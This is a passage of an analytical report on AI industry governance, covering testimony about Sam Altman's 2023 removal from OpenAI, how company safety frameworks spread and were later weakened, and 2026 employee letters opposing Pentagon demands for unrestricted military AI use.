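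Nadella had meanwhile offered to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI to work at Microsoft. He testified that he wanted to keep them from joining Google or Musk's xAI, or from starting a new company: "We wanted to hang on to the band." OpenAI's employees then wrote to the board, threatening to quit and join Altman at Microsoft. More than 750 people, a large majority of the staff, signed within days. Murati signed first, and early on Monday she told Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, that Sutskever had signed too.

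On Tuesday 21 November, Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed names for a new board. OpenAI announced that night that he would return.

### Safety or candour

The directors' reasons mostly concerned honesty and oversight. According to Fortune (2026), Toner described "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, involving Altman's candour and his resistance to the board. McCauley listed resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders. Neither said the board removed him to stop a particular model.

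Sutskever linked Altman's conduct to safety more directly, calling it "not conducive to safe AGI", as quoted in Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. Murati, who had supplied much of his evidence, said her own concerns were "completely management related". *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces an email from the Sunday of that week, in which Kevin Scott told colleagues at Microsoft that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds" with Altman over various issues. Scott was not on the board and was giving his best understanding.

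One alleged lie did concern a safety check, the review that an internal OpenAI board gave new models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts Murati's testimony that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review, and that she didn't believe he had been telling the truth. Sutskever included the episode in his memo and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, but he conceded in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He also realised in hindsight that he hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed it. The testimony is much weaker evidence that OpenAI skipped a safety review than that Altman misled Murati, who was describing what he had told her directly.

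Schizer told the jury that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove the facts.

Candour and safety are hard to separate here because the directors couldn't easily check safety themselves and had to rely on what managers told them. According to Lopatto, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry and said the review board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A chief executive who misleads directors about a review weakens their control over safety, even if the model is harmless.

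Altman's lack of candour was probably the main reason the directors dismissed him, and safety made it seem more urgent. Their testimony gives little reason to think they would have dismissed an honest chief executive for releasing models quickly, and they might well have dismissed one as evasive as Altman at an ordinary company. McCauley said that the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". Murati also texted Altman that the directors didn't want his "hand on agi". Although this is her paraphrase, it is the best evidence from the week of the removal that they were thinking about dangerous technology.

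After Altman's return, two new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI's March 2024 summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) barred defence witnesses from telling the jury that a prominent law firm had independently investigated. This appears to be the WilmerHale investigation. The judge thought allowing that testimony would require a "mini-trial" about the investigation.

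Altman denied the charge of dishonesty, calling himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", saying there had been "misunderstandings", and telling the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Gold and Delouya (2026) reported in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that when Musk's lawyer cited the accusations against him, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it.

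### Why employees signed

Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter despite their complaints about Altman, and both seem to have preferred his return to the company's collapse. Murati, who signed first, testified that he had at times deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever had written 52 pages against Altman, and said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

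Other employees may have been loyal to Altman. Hundreds posted hearts in support of his return, and many wrote that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". But the slogan is as much about the staff as about Altman, and some people may have joined the public campaign because colleagues would notice if they didn't. Private messages from junior employees would be better evidence of loyalty than public posts.

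Employees also owned shares, and OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some. Sutskever testified that he wasn't concerned about losing his own equity that weekend. His lawyer told him not to reveal what it was worth, and few witnesses would readily admit to a financial motive. A fair test would be to compare employees who could sell a lot of shares with recent recruits who had none to sell. If both groups were equally likely to sign, money can't explain much of the support.

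Fear of collapse has the most evidence behind it. Murati testified to a "catastrophic risk of falling apart", with rivals trying to recruit OpenAI's staff, as reported in Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. She expressed the same fear at the time, asking Nadella on Monday for a public statement of support so that OpenAI wouldn't lose researchers "to Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind and Musk). However, this evidence comes from an executive whose job was to hold the company together, and a lower-ranking engineer might have signed because their colleagues had.

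The staff's position may have resembled Granovetter's burning theatre. Many might have stayed under a new chief executive if they could have counted on everyone else to stay. Once they expected their colleagues to leave, staying became foolish, and Microsoft's offer gave them somewhere to go together. The times of the signatures would help to test this. A jump straight after the offer would suggest that the offer mattered, while a steady spread through teams would suggest that colleagues influenced one another.

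### Why the directors gave way

Emerson's theory implies that employees have power over a board to the extent that the board needs them. But when Altman asked whether it was time to send the employees' letter, Murati texted that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Toner's reported remark about letting the company be destroyed suggests the same. Under Emerson's theory, if the directors had needed nothing from the staff, the threat to quit should have had no effect.

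Microsoft's offer probably meant that a mass departure would defeat the directors' purpose, which was to take OpenAI out of Altman's hands. If OpenAI had collapsed without the offer, Altman would have lost the organisation. The offer let him continue the same work at Microsoft, with many of the same people and no nonprofit board above him. This is an inference from the order of events, not testimony, but it would explain why directors who seemed willing to lose the company still gave way.

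Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors had a majority. Their formal control let them dismiss Altman, but they couldn't use it to keep the staff at work.

Microsoft had no such vote, which makes this one of the clearest cases of network power in the industry. But its power was limited, because it couldn't prevent a dismissal it didn't know about and it needed OpenAI's employees too. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that he was "very worried that the employees were all going to leave en masse", which he said would be bad for both companies. The employees therefore had leverage over Microsoft as well as the board.

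### The directors' own ties

The four directors kept their plan secret and acted unanimously. Sutskever's deposition suggests that he and the independent directors had a shared worry, and a shared source in Murati, more than a long friendship. He hadn't dealt with Toner or McCauley often in 2023, and at one point after Toner's October article he had supported removing her from the board.

The directors needed Murati's support most, and they did not keep it. Toner testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in it. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati had said she would serve as interim chief executive only if the directors could "legitimize" their decision, but Toner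 thought Murati was the person who could do that.

Murati's version is less damning. She testified that she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her, that she supported his return, and that the directors had not followed a trustworthy process. Both women may be right if the directors took Murati's complaints to mean that she would help replace Altman, when she only wanted him to behave better.

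Murati was also a broker in Burt's sense that week, because she was in touch with Altman, the directors, the staff and Microsoft while these groups were barely talking to one another. By Burt's theory, this should have given her an advantage. She did influence events, but because she was useful to every side, she had awkward things to explain to all of them, and she lost the interim post within days.

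Secrecy helped the directors act, but it left them with few allies because they couldn't prepare the staff or ask Nadella how he would respond. Sutskever said he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. He seriously misjudged them, despite having worked with them for years.

Coleman's idea of closure helps to explain why the directors were punished rather than Altman. Murati complained of him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". That can go on for a long time if the two people never discuss what he told them. The memo was an attempt to put such accounts together, but only a few people saw it. The dismissal was public, and within hours employees, executives and investors were talking to one another about it.

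Inexperience may also explain why the directors failed. Sutskever thought they had rushed because they were "inexperienced" in board matters, and Nadella called the affair "amateur city". A board that had prepared a fuller public explanation, found a willing successor and phoned Microsoft might have succeeded even if everyone's personal ties had been the same, so this failure doesn't show that Altman's network would have defeated a competent board.

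### Who chose the new board

GeekWire describes an unredacted copy of Tuesday's text messages among Altman, Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in which Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

Altman then proposed a board of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. Smith considered Summers "too risky a proposition". Altman wasn't happy with the arrangement either, but he wanted to save the company and asked whether Microsoft could live with it.

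Microsoft doesn't clearly pass Dahl's test for power. Summers joined the board despite Smith's doubts about him. Greene and Gordon stayed off it, but this would show a Microsoft veto only if somebody else had seriously wanted them on it, and Scott himself had suggested Gordon. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined four months later. He testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. Microsoft clearly had access that few outsiders could get, but it did not dictate who joined the board.

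The old directors also got something. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman stayed off the board until 2024. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left it.

Microsoft seems to have given little weight to safety experience when it suggested board members. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his candidates had a safety background, Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity to ensure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's readiness for more powerful AI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the "same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. At the end of 2024, a year after the board changed, OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team. The old directors might have been unable or unwilling to prevent this if they had stayed.

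### A verdict about dates

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said during the trial that it "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). But the jurors didn't have to decide whom to believe about November 2023, because on 18 May 2026 they found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims.

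Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The cut-off dates for his three claims were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jurors found that any harm to him occurred before those dates. The board dismissed Altman more than a year after the latest of them, so the verdict neither clears him of dishonesty nor shows that the directors were wrong about safety.

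Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has done so. xAI had an appeal before that court in July 2026, in a separate case about trade secrets.

### Witnesses with something to lose

Almost everyone who testified had an interest in how the story came out:

- Altman was defending his job, because Musk wanted the court to remove him.
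- Nadella's company was both a defendant and one of OpenAI's largest investors.
- Murati runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, and had to explain why she had both complained about Altman and supported his return.
- Sutskever had founded another competitor, but he still owned OpenAI shares and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.
- Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had cost them their seats.

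Testimony is more believable when it goes against the witness's interest. Sutskever held shares in OpenAI, which gave him a reason to protect its reputation, but he still confirmed what he had written about Altman. He also admitted that he hadn't checked much of it, which made him look careless.

The testimony also depends on memory, and Sutskever, who gave his deposition almost two years after the events, couldn't recall when the directors had asked for his memo. Lawyers chose the extracts that the jury saw from several depositions, and most of the public knows the testimony only through reporters. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* has Murati describing Musk as "creating chaos", whereas Khaleej Times says she meant Altman. Khaleej Times is almost certainly right, because Murati had already complained to Altman in writing in 2022 that "constant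 panic" about projects was generating "chaos and churn".

Messages from the week of Altman's removal don't depend on memory, but their writers also had reasons not to be fully honest. In one text, Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he couldn't be chief executive, though she had given them some of those reasons herself.

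## How safety frameworks spread from company to company

In December 2023, a month after Sam Altman's return, OpenAI published a policy on how it would test new models for dangerous abilities and how it would respond if it found them. Anthropic had published a similar policy three months earlier, and ten more companies followed by the end of 2025. These policies, known as safety frameworks, are the best-documented case of a safety norm spreading through the industry. Because they are dated, it is fairly easy to tell when each company adopted one, but much harder to tell why.

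### Where the idea came from

Anthropic announced in March 2023 that it planned to make safety commitments that outsiders could understand, and it released its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, write that Anthropic developed the policy with the evaluator METR. METR, then called ARC Evals, was a project of the Alignment Research Center until it became a separate nonprofit that December.

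METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, sets out the general idea. A developer decides in advance which abilities would be too dangerous for its current safeguards, tests for them regularly, and promises to stop if a model has them before the safeguards improve. The developer also lets outsiders check that it is keeping this promise.

Suppose tests show that a new model from Northgate, the imaginary developer, could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Northgate would have to block that help before it let anyone, including its own staff, use the model. If it couldn't also protect the model from theft, it would have to stop building models with that ability until it could.

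METR thought this would appeal to people who wanted to halt AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since each side expected the tests to prove it right. Some readers feared such policies would look like a substitute for regulation, and METR revised its page a month later to make clear that they weren't meant as one.

METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the content and design, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Christiano and Karnofsky had once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the idea developed among people who had known one another for years.

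Who influenced whom is harder to establish. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) credits METR with introducing the framework on which Anthropic modelled its policy. But Anthropic published first, and METR's page cites Anthropic among those already discussing the idea. The two may have developed it together.

### Three routes to similarity

In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. They described three routes:

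- Pressure: a government, or another organisation that the company depends on, demands a practice. Northgate might write a safety framework because a law requires one or because its largest customer won't sign a contract without it.
- Imitation: when nobody knows what works, companies copy an organisation that seems successful or respectable.
- Shared professional training: people who studied the same subjects, belong to the same associations and move between the same employers bring the same idea of good practice with them.

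Pressure includes the kind of dependence that Emerson described. The professional route is closer to the explanation based on trust, although two people can learn the same methods without liking each other. A company can imitate another without having any tie to it.

DiMaggio and Powell acknowledged that the routes are often hard to tell apart in practice. They also argued that organisations can grow more alike without getting better at their work. A safety framework could spread to every developer because it makes a company look responsible, even if it does nothing to reduce the danger.

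### From one company to twelve

OpenAI called its policy the Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Magic, a much smaller developer, followed in July. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) credits METR with a "crucial role in popularizing the concept" but doesn't identify anyone METR persuaded at these companies.

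All three routes could have led to OpenAI's framework. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, and its safety researchers came from the same circles as METR's and Anthropic's. Anthropic also wanted other companies to copy its framework. One aim given in its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2024, is to show the "viability as possible standards" of such policies, and the company later described its approach as "exportable". Finally, the British government had published guidance on such policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and researchers had compared several companies' statements with that guidance. OpenAI's internal drafts from that autumn would help show which of these routes mattered.

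Competitors could also talk regularly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information about risks. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all belong to it. Anthropic wrote that conversations there had helped it choose which dangers to cover.

Governments then took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025 (Pistillo 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*). The number of signatories later grew to 20. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. This international pledge was essentially METR's proposal, which had been one company's policy eight months earlier.

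By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks. Alaga and colleagues had counted only four in September 2024, so most came after the Seoul pledge. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which hadn't signed, hadn't published either. But the companies that signed may have been the ones already willing to write a framework. The other eight signatories, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, broke the promise without any obvious penalty.

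The frameworks also reached companies far from the circle of San Francisco friends behind the first one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that South Korea's Naver planned to test its models every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Anthropic's original policy had also set a three-month interval, along with a sixfold safety margin between a model's current abilities and the dangerous ones. Naver appears to have copied these numbers, either from Anthropic or from a source that both companies used. METR had published sample wording that anyone could borrow.

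SaferAI, the organisation that employed Stelling and colleagues, contributed to the safety framework of at least one company, G42 in the United Arab Emirates. DiMaggio and Powell noted that consultants carry the same few organisational models from client to client.

The idea also reached China, where state-backed industry bodies have organised their own safety pledges. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" that call for extra safeguards and "red lines" that can stop further development. They offered it as a model for other developers, but most in China have yet to adopt anything like it.

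| Step | Most likely route | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Shared profession, through METR | Fairly sure that METR contributed, unsure who influenced whom |
| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | Any of the three | Very unsure |
| Google DeepMind's framework, May 2024 | Imitation or shared profession, with some pressure from the Seoul summit that month | Unsure |
| Nine more companies, July 2024 to December 2025 | Government pressure, without legal force | Fairly sure about the timing, less sure that the others would not have published anyway |
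| Naver's testing schedule | Imitation | Fairly sure, though not of whom it copied |
| Legal duties to have a framework, from 2025 | Pressure | Very sure |

The two steps that would show most about ties between rival developers, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, are unfortunately the hardest to explain.

### How the frameworks scored

All 12 companies have frameworks, but the contents differ a great deal. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria give equal weight to finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, meaning who makes the decisions and who checks them.

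Each company could score between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the subjects, a second did it for governance, and two others reviewed all 780 scores. The team looked only at the frameworks and ignored what companies had published elsewhere.

| Company | Overall | Governance |
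|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The low totals partly reflect a deliberately demanding standard. An imaginary company that had copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18 per cent. On governance, it would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20 per cent.

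All of those answers are public, but only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for its framework, and only G42 had a committee of managers dedicated to AI risk. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Companies seem to have copied the idea of a framework more readily than the parts that would limit their managers, as DiMaggio and Powell might have predicted.

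A score measures what a company has written, which may be better or worse than what it does. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its testing, despite having promised to share such results. Scores also depend on the criteria chosen. Another project, AI Lab Watch, looks at a wider range of behaviour and gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. G42's high score also deserves some caution, because SaferAI had helped to write the document that SaferAI staff then graded. They disclosed this, but a company advised by SaferAI was well placed to do well on SaferAI's criteria.

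### Did investors and developers become alike?

If investment ties spread safety practices, investors and the developers they fund should have unusually similar safety frameworks, whichever side influenced the other. The comparison here uses governance scores from Stelling and colleagues, who didn't test this prediction themselves.

Anthropic's score differs from those of the other 11 companies by an average of 29 percentage points. The gap is 28 points for Amazon, which invested in Anthropic, and 37 for Google DeepMind, whose parent company also invested. Neither company is noticeably closer to Anthropic than average. OpenAI's score differs from the others' by an average of 17 points but from Microsoft's by only 10, which slightly supports the idea that companies linked by investment have similar scores.

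Three pairs are too few to settle the question. Anthropic scores well partly because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it set up to limit investors' power and which Amazon has no reason to copy. Amazon and Microsoft also had much less at stake if their strongest models were less capable than those of the developers they funded. And engineers could share practices that don't appear in a framework.

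The scores for protecting models from theft also show little sign of copying. Amazon scores highest, at 74 per cent, as one might expect of a company that runs data centres, while Anthropic scores 40 per cent. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, so it may benefit from Amazon's security without describing it, and the gap in scores could overstate the difference in practice.

On balance, the comparison counts against the strong claim that a large investment is enough to make two companies govern risk in similar ways. It provides little evidence about narrower influence, such as an engineer at Amazon adopting one of Anthropic's tests. Successive drafts of Amazon's framework would be better evidence, especially if Amazon had borrowed more from Anthropic than from developers it hadn't funded.

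### The promise to pause

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if it couldn't give a dangerous model the required protection from theft, it would pause training on any model at least as capable until it could. It also promised to replace a released model with a weaker one if it couldn't make the released model safe enough. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced these general promises with narrower ones.

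| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses training, or withdraws the model if temporary measures fail | No general promise to pause |
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and a clear lead | The same rule | It delays until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
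| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | The same rule | It delays until it matches them |
| A rival reaches a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards | It may continue, but must publish its reasoning about rivals |

A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By the time such a model exists, the most likely situation is probably that several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Version 3.0 doesn't commit Anthropic to any delay in that case.

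The condition about rivals also becomes harder to meet as more of them catch up. If each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all of them do is 66 per cent with four rivals (0.9⁴) and 39 per cent with nine (0.9⁹). In practice the chances aren't independent, since a company that sees one rival cut its safeguards may cut its own.

Anthropic called this a "collective action problem". It argued that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to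 following them unilaterally". Mowshowitz found the same division in Anthropic's later share filing.

The argument is partly reasonable, because a pause by one of several close competitors might achieve little. But Anthropic's rivals can make the same argument, and a promise that lapses under competition is weakest under heavy commercial pressure. The argument also leaves Anthropic free to keep selling its models, and we can't tell from the policy how much Anthropic was motivated by principle and how much by sales.

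According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, METR's policy director saw the change as further evidence that society isn't prepared for catastrophic risks from AI. The director also feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises gradually and no single step is alarming enough to make anyone stop. A fixed threshold is meant to prevent this by requiring a company to act when a model crosses it, however small the last step was.

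However, METR's 2023 proposal had already allowed a developer to continue if its rivals' progress was too dangerous. The developer would first have to try everything else, including lobbying intensively for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Version 3.0 keeps parts of this. Anthropic must admit when its models pose significant risks, describe its efforts to get regulation, and get approval from both its board and the Trust if comparisons with rivals play a major part in a decision to proceed. The main difference is that METR treated continuing without adequate safeguards as an emergency exception to a promise not to do so, while Anthropic no longer makes that promise in general.

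Version 3.0 also adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some cases, have outsiders review it. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or be a relative, romantic partner or housemate of anyone who works there. Such a rule would have excluded several people who were part of the field's early history. But it doesn't exclude old friends and former colleagues, who are much more common and might find it just as awkward to write a harsh review.

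### Earlier retreats

Anthropic had also made its policy less demanding before version 3.0. In May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the standard for protecting models from theft so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders among Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic first applied the standard that same month, to Claude Opus 4. The company said that thefts by such insiders added little to the particular dangers the standard addressed.

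xAI's draft framework had set specific limits on its models' abilities. The final version, in August 2025, left them out, and xAI's Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's limits on hacking. The company also changed many statements of what it "would" do into what it "may" do. Google DeepMind's third version replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function", and for the first time allowed the company to consider how little its model would add to the risks from competitors' models.

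OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar clauses about competitors. So the companies seem to have converged on an exception as well as a safeguard, and the same three routes could explain it. Lawyers at one company may have copied another company's clause, safety staff may have come to agree that a lone pause was pointless, or the companies may have reached the same clause separately because they all faced competition.

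The changes at xAI and Google DeepMind came before version 3.0, so they can't have been responses to it. It isn't clear whether any rival weakened its policy afterwards because Anthropic had weakened its own. The best evidence would be that a company cited Anthropic's decision in its internal discussions, or that one dropped a plan to make a firm promise to pause.

Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for explaining version 3.0 at length, which the other two companies hadn't done for their changes. An explanation lets outsiders debate whether a company is learning or backing down, but it doesn't restore the promise. The 49 per cent for governance applies to version 2.2, not the policy that replaced it.

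### What the law now requires

Some of the norm no longer depends on what developers think of one another. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues summarise the main rules:

- California: since 1 January 2026, every large frontier developer has had to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. It must report an incident within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million.
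- New York: a very similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents, and fines for repeat offences can reach $3 million.
- European Union: providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have binding duties to manage serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for a safety framework with defined levels of risk, or they can prove it in another way.

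A developer covered by these laws can't drop its framework just because its rivals have, or keep quiet about a serious incident to avoid embarrassing a friend. But the American laws give it considerable freedom to decide how dangerous a model must be before safeguards apply, and neither those laws nor the European code specifies exactly when a company should stop training. Managers still make those choices, influenced by anyone whose opinion or cooperation they need.

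California's law also unintentionally gives developers a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for violating their own frameworks and each precise promise adds to that risk. Anthropic released Version 3.0 less than two months after the law took effect, but the law may not have caused the change. The company had published a separate compliance document in December 2025, so its promise to pause may never have been legally enforceable.

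## What employees' letters and executives' joint pledges achieved in 2026

Managers wrote the safety frameworks and can weaken them, but employees have sometimes blocked their managers' plans. In March 2018 Google's staff learned that the company was working for the American military on an AI programme called Project Maven. About 3,000 of them signed a letter against it, and in June Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract.

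In *Activism by the AI Community*, Haydn Belfield attributed successes like this to AI researchers' shared culture and scarce skills. They went to the same few conferences and had similar ideas about their responsibilities, so they could agree on what to oppose, and their employers couldn't easily replace them. In a small survey of British technology workers, 16 per cent of those in AI had left a company because they thought its products might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers overall.

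Belfield also described AI workers as a "veto player", a term political scientists use for someone whose agreement is needed for anything to change. Google's managers and the Pentagon seem to have thought they were the only parties to the deal until the staff refused.

He didn't assume this would last. Universities were training more AI specialists, who would be easier to replace and might not share the older researchers' outlook. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that stopped them from speaking publicly even after they left. Google has also since made protest harder. A source told Fortune (2026) that the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Project Maven.

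### The Pentagon's demand

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". The military already used Anthropic's Claude in its most sensitive work, but Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human oversight.

Officials said they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or rush autonomous weapons into use. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, they mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security. They also worried that Anthropic might question a use of its models at a critical moment, which Anthropic denied. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, called Dario Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex".

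On Thursday 26 February, employees of Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They argued that the government was trying to make each company fear "that the other will give in", and hoped their leaders would stand together and refuse the two uses that Anthropic had ruled out. The number of signatures grew quickly:

- An early count in The Decoder had 175 people from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI.
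- On 27 February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the total at more than 200.
- Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* then reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google.
- On 28 February there were 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. WrittenlyHub is a minor site, but its figures fit the others.
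- On 10 March, Fortune (2026) gave a total of nearly 900. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put it at nearly 1,000.

More than 100 people who worked on AI at Google also wrote to Jeff Dean, then its chief scientist, to ask for the same limits.

### OpenAI's version of the limits

In a memo that Thursday evening, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company had long opposed using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. He called the dispute an issue for the whole industry. He also wanted a deal that would let the military use OpenAI's models in classified work, where they could replace Claude.

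Altman hoped for a contract covering every use except those that were "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. OpenAI also wanted researchers with security clearances to track how the military used its models, and wanted to keep the models in data centres rather than in weapons.

These exceptions could be narrower than Anthropic's limits. Suppose the law let an agency buy the phone location records of millions of Americans and search them for suspicious patterns. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would presumably stop Claude from helping, but a ban on only unlawful surveillance would not apply. To refuse, OpenAI would have to argue that the work was unsuited to the cloud, which is a hard argument to make about searching a large database. Similarly, a model in a distant data centre could choose targets for a connected drone,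 even though it couldn't steer one that had lost its connection.

By 28 February, OpenAI had signed its own military deal, and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Altman's memo is evidence of what he hoped to get, but OpenAI's contract may be stricter or looser than that.

The government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and banned its technology, while rival companies pursued or expanded defence deals, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Employees of rival companies then filed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic's legal challenge. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy. By May, Google had a Pentagon deal too. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that around a thousand people had signed a protest letter to Google's management, about a third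 as many as in 2018.

### Why the veto failed

Emerson's theory explains this outcome fairly well. Anthropic's power over the Pentagon depended on how hard Claude was to replace. Officials didn't regard xAI's Grok as a full substitute, so if OpenAI and Google had both refused, the Pentagon might have had to accept the limits or lose access to the best models. The letter was an attempt to form the kind of coalition Emerson described, and it failed once OpenAI signed with the Pentagon.

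The employee veto Belfield describes works on only one company at a time. In 2018 Google's staff could stop Google from working on Project Maven, but they couldn't stop the Pentagon from hiring another company. In 2026 the Pentagon needed only one capable company whose staff would tolerate a deal. The more such companies there are, the less any group of employees can prevent.

The letter also put much less pressure on managers than OpenAI staff's 2023 threat to resign, because its signatories wrote that they hoped their leaders would refuse.

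The letter may still have influenced what Altman said, since he sent his memo on the day his employees were signing the letter. But he had other reasons to send it. Talks with the Pentagon were speeding up, and he needed his staff to accept the outcome. A draft of the memo written before the letter appeared would show whether he had already planned to take Anthropic's side.

Having worked together did not create solidarity between the two chief executives, who had become fierce competitors. Amodei accused Altman of offering "dictator-style praise to Trump". Employees had less to gain than their managers from a competitor's lost contract, which may be why they found it easier to defend Anthropic.

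### A petition that the boss signed

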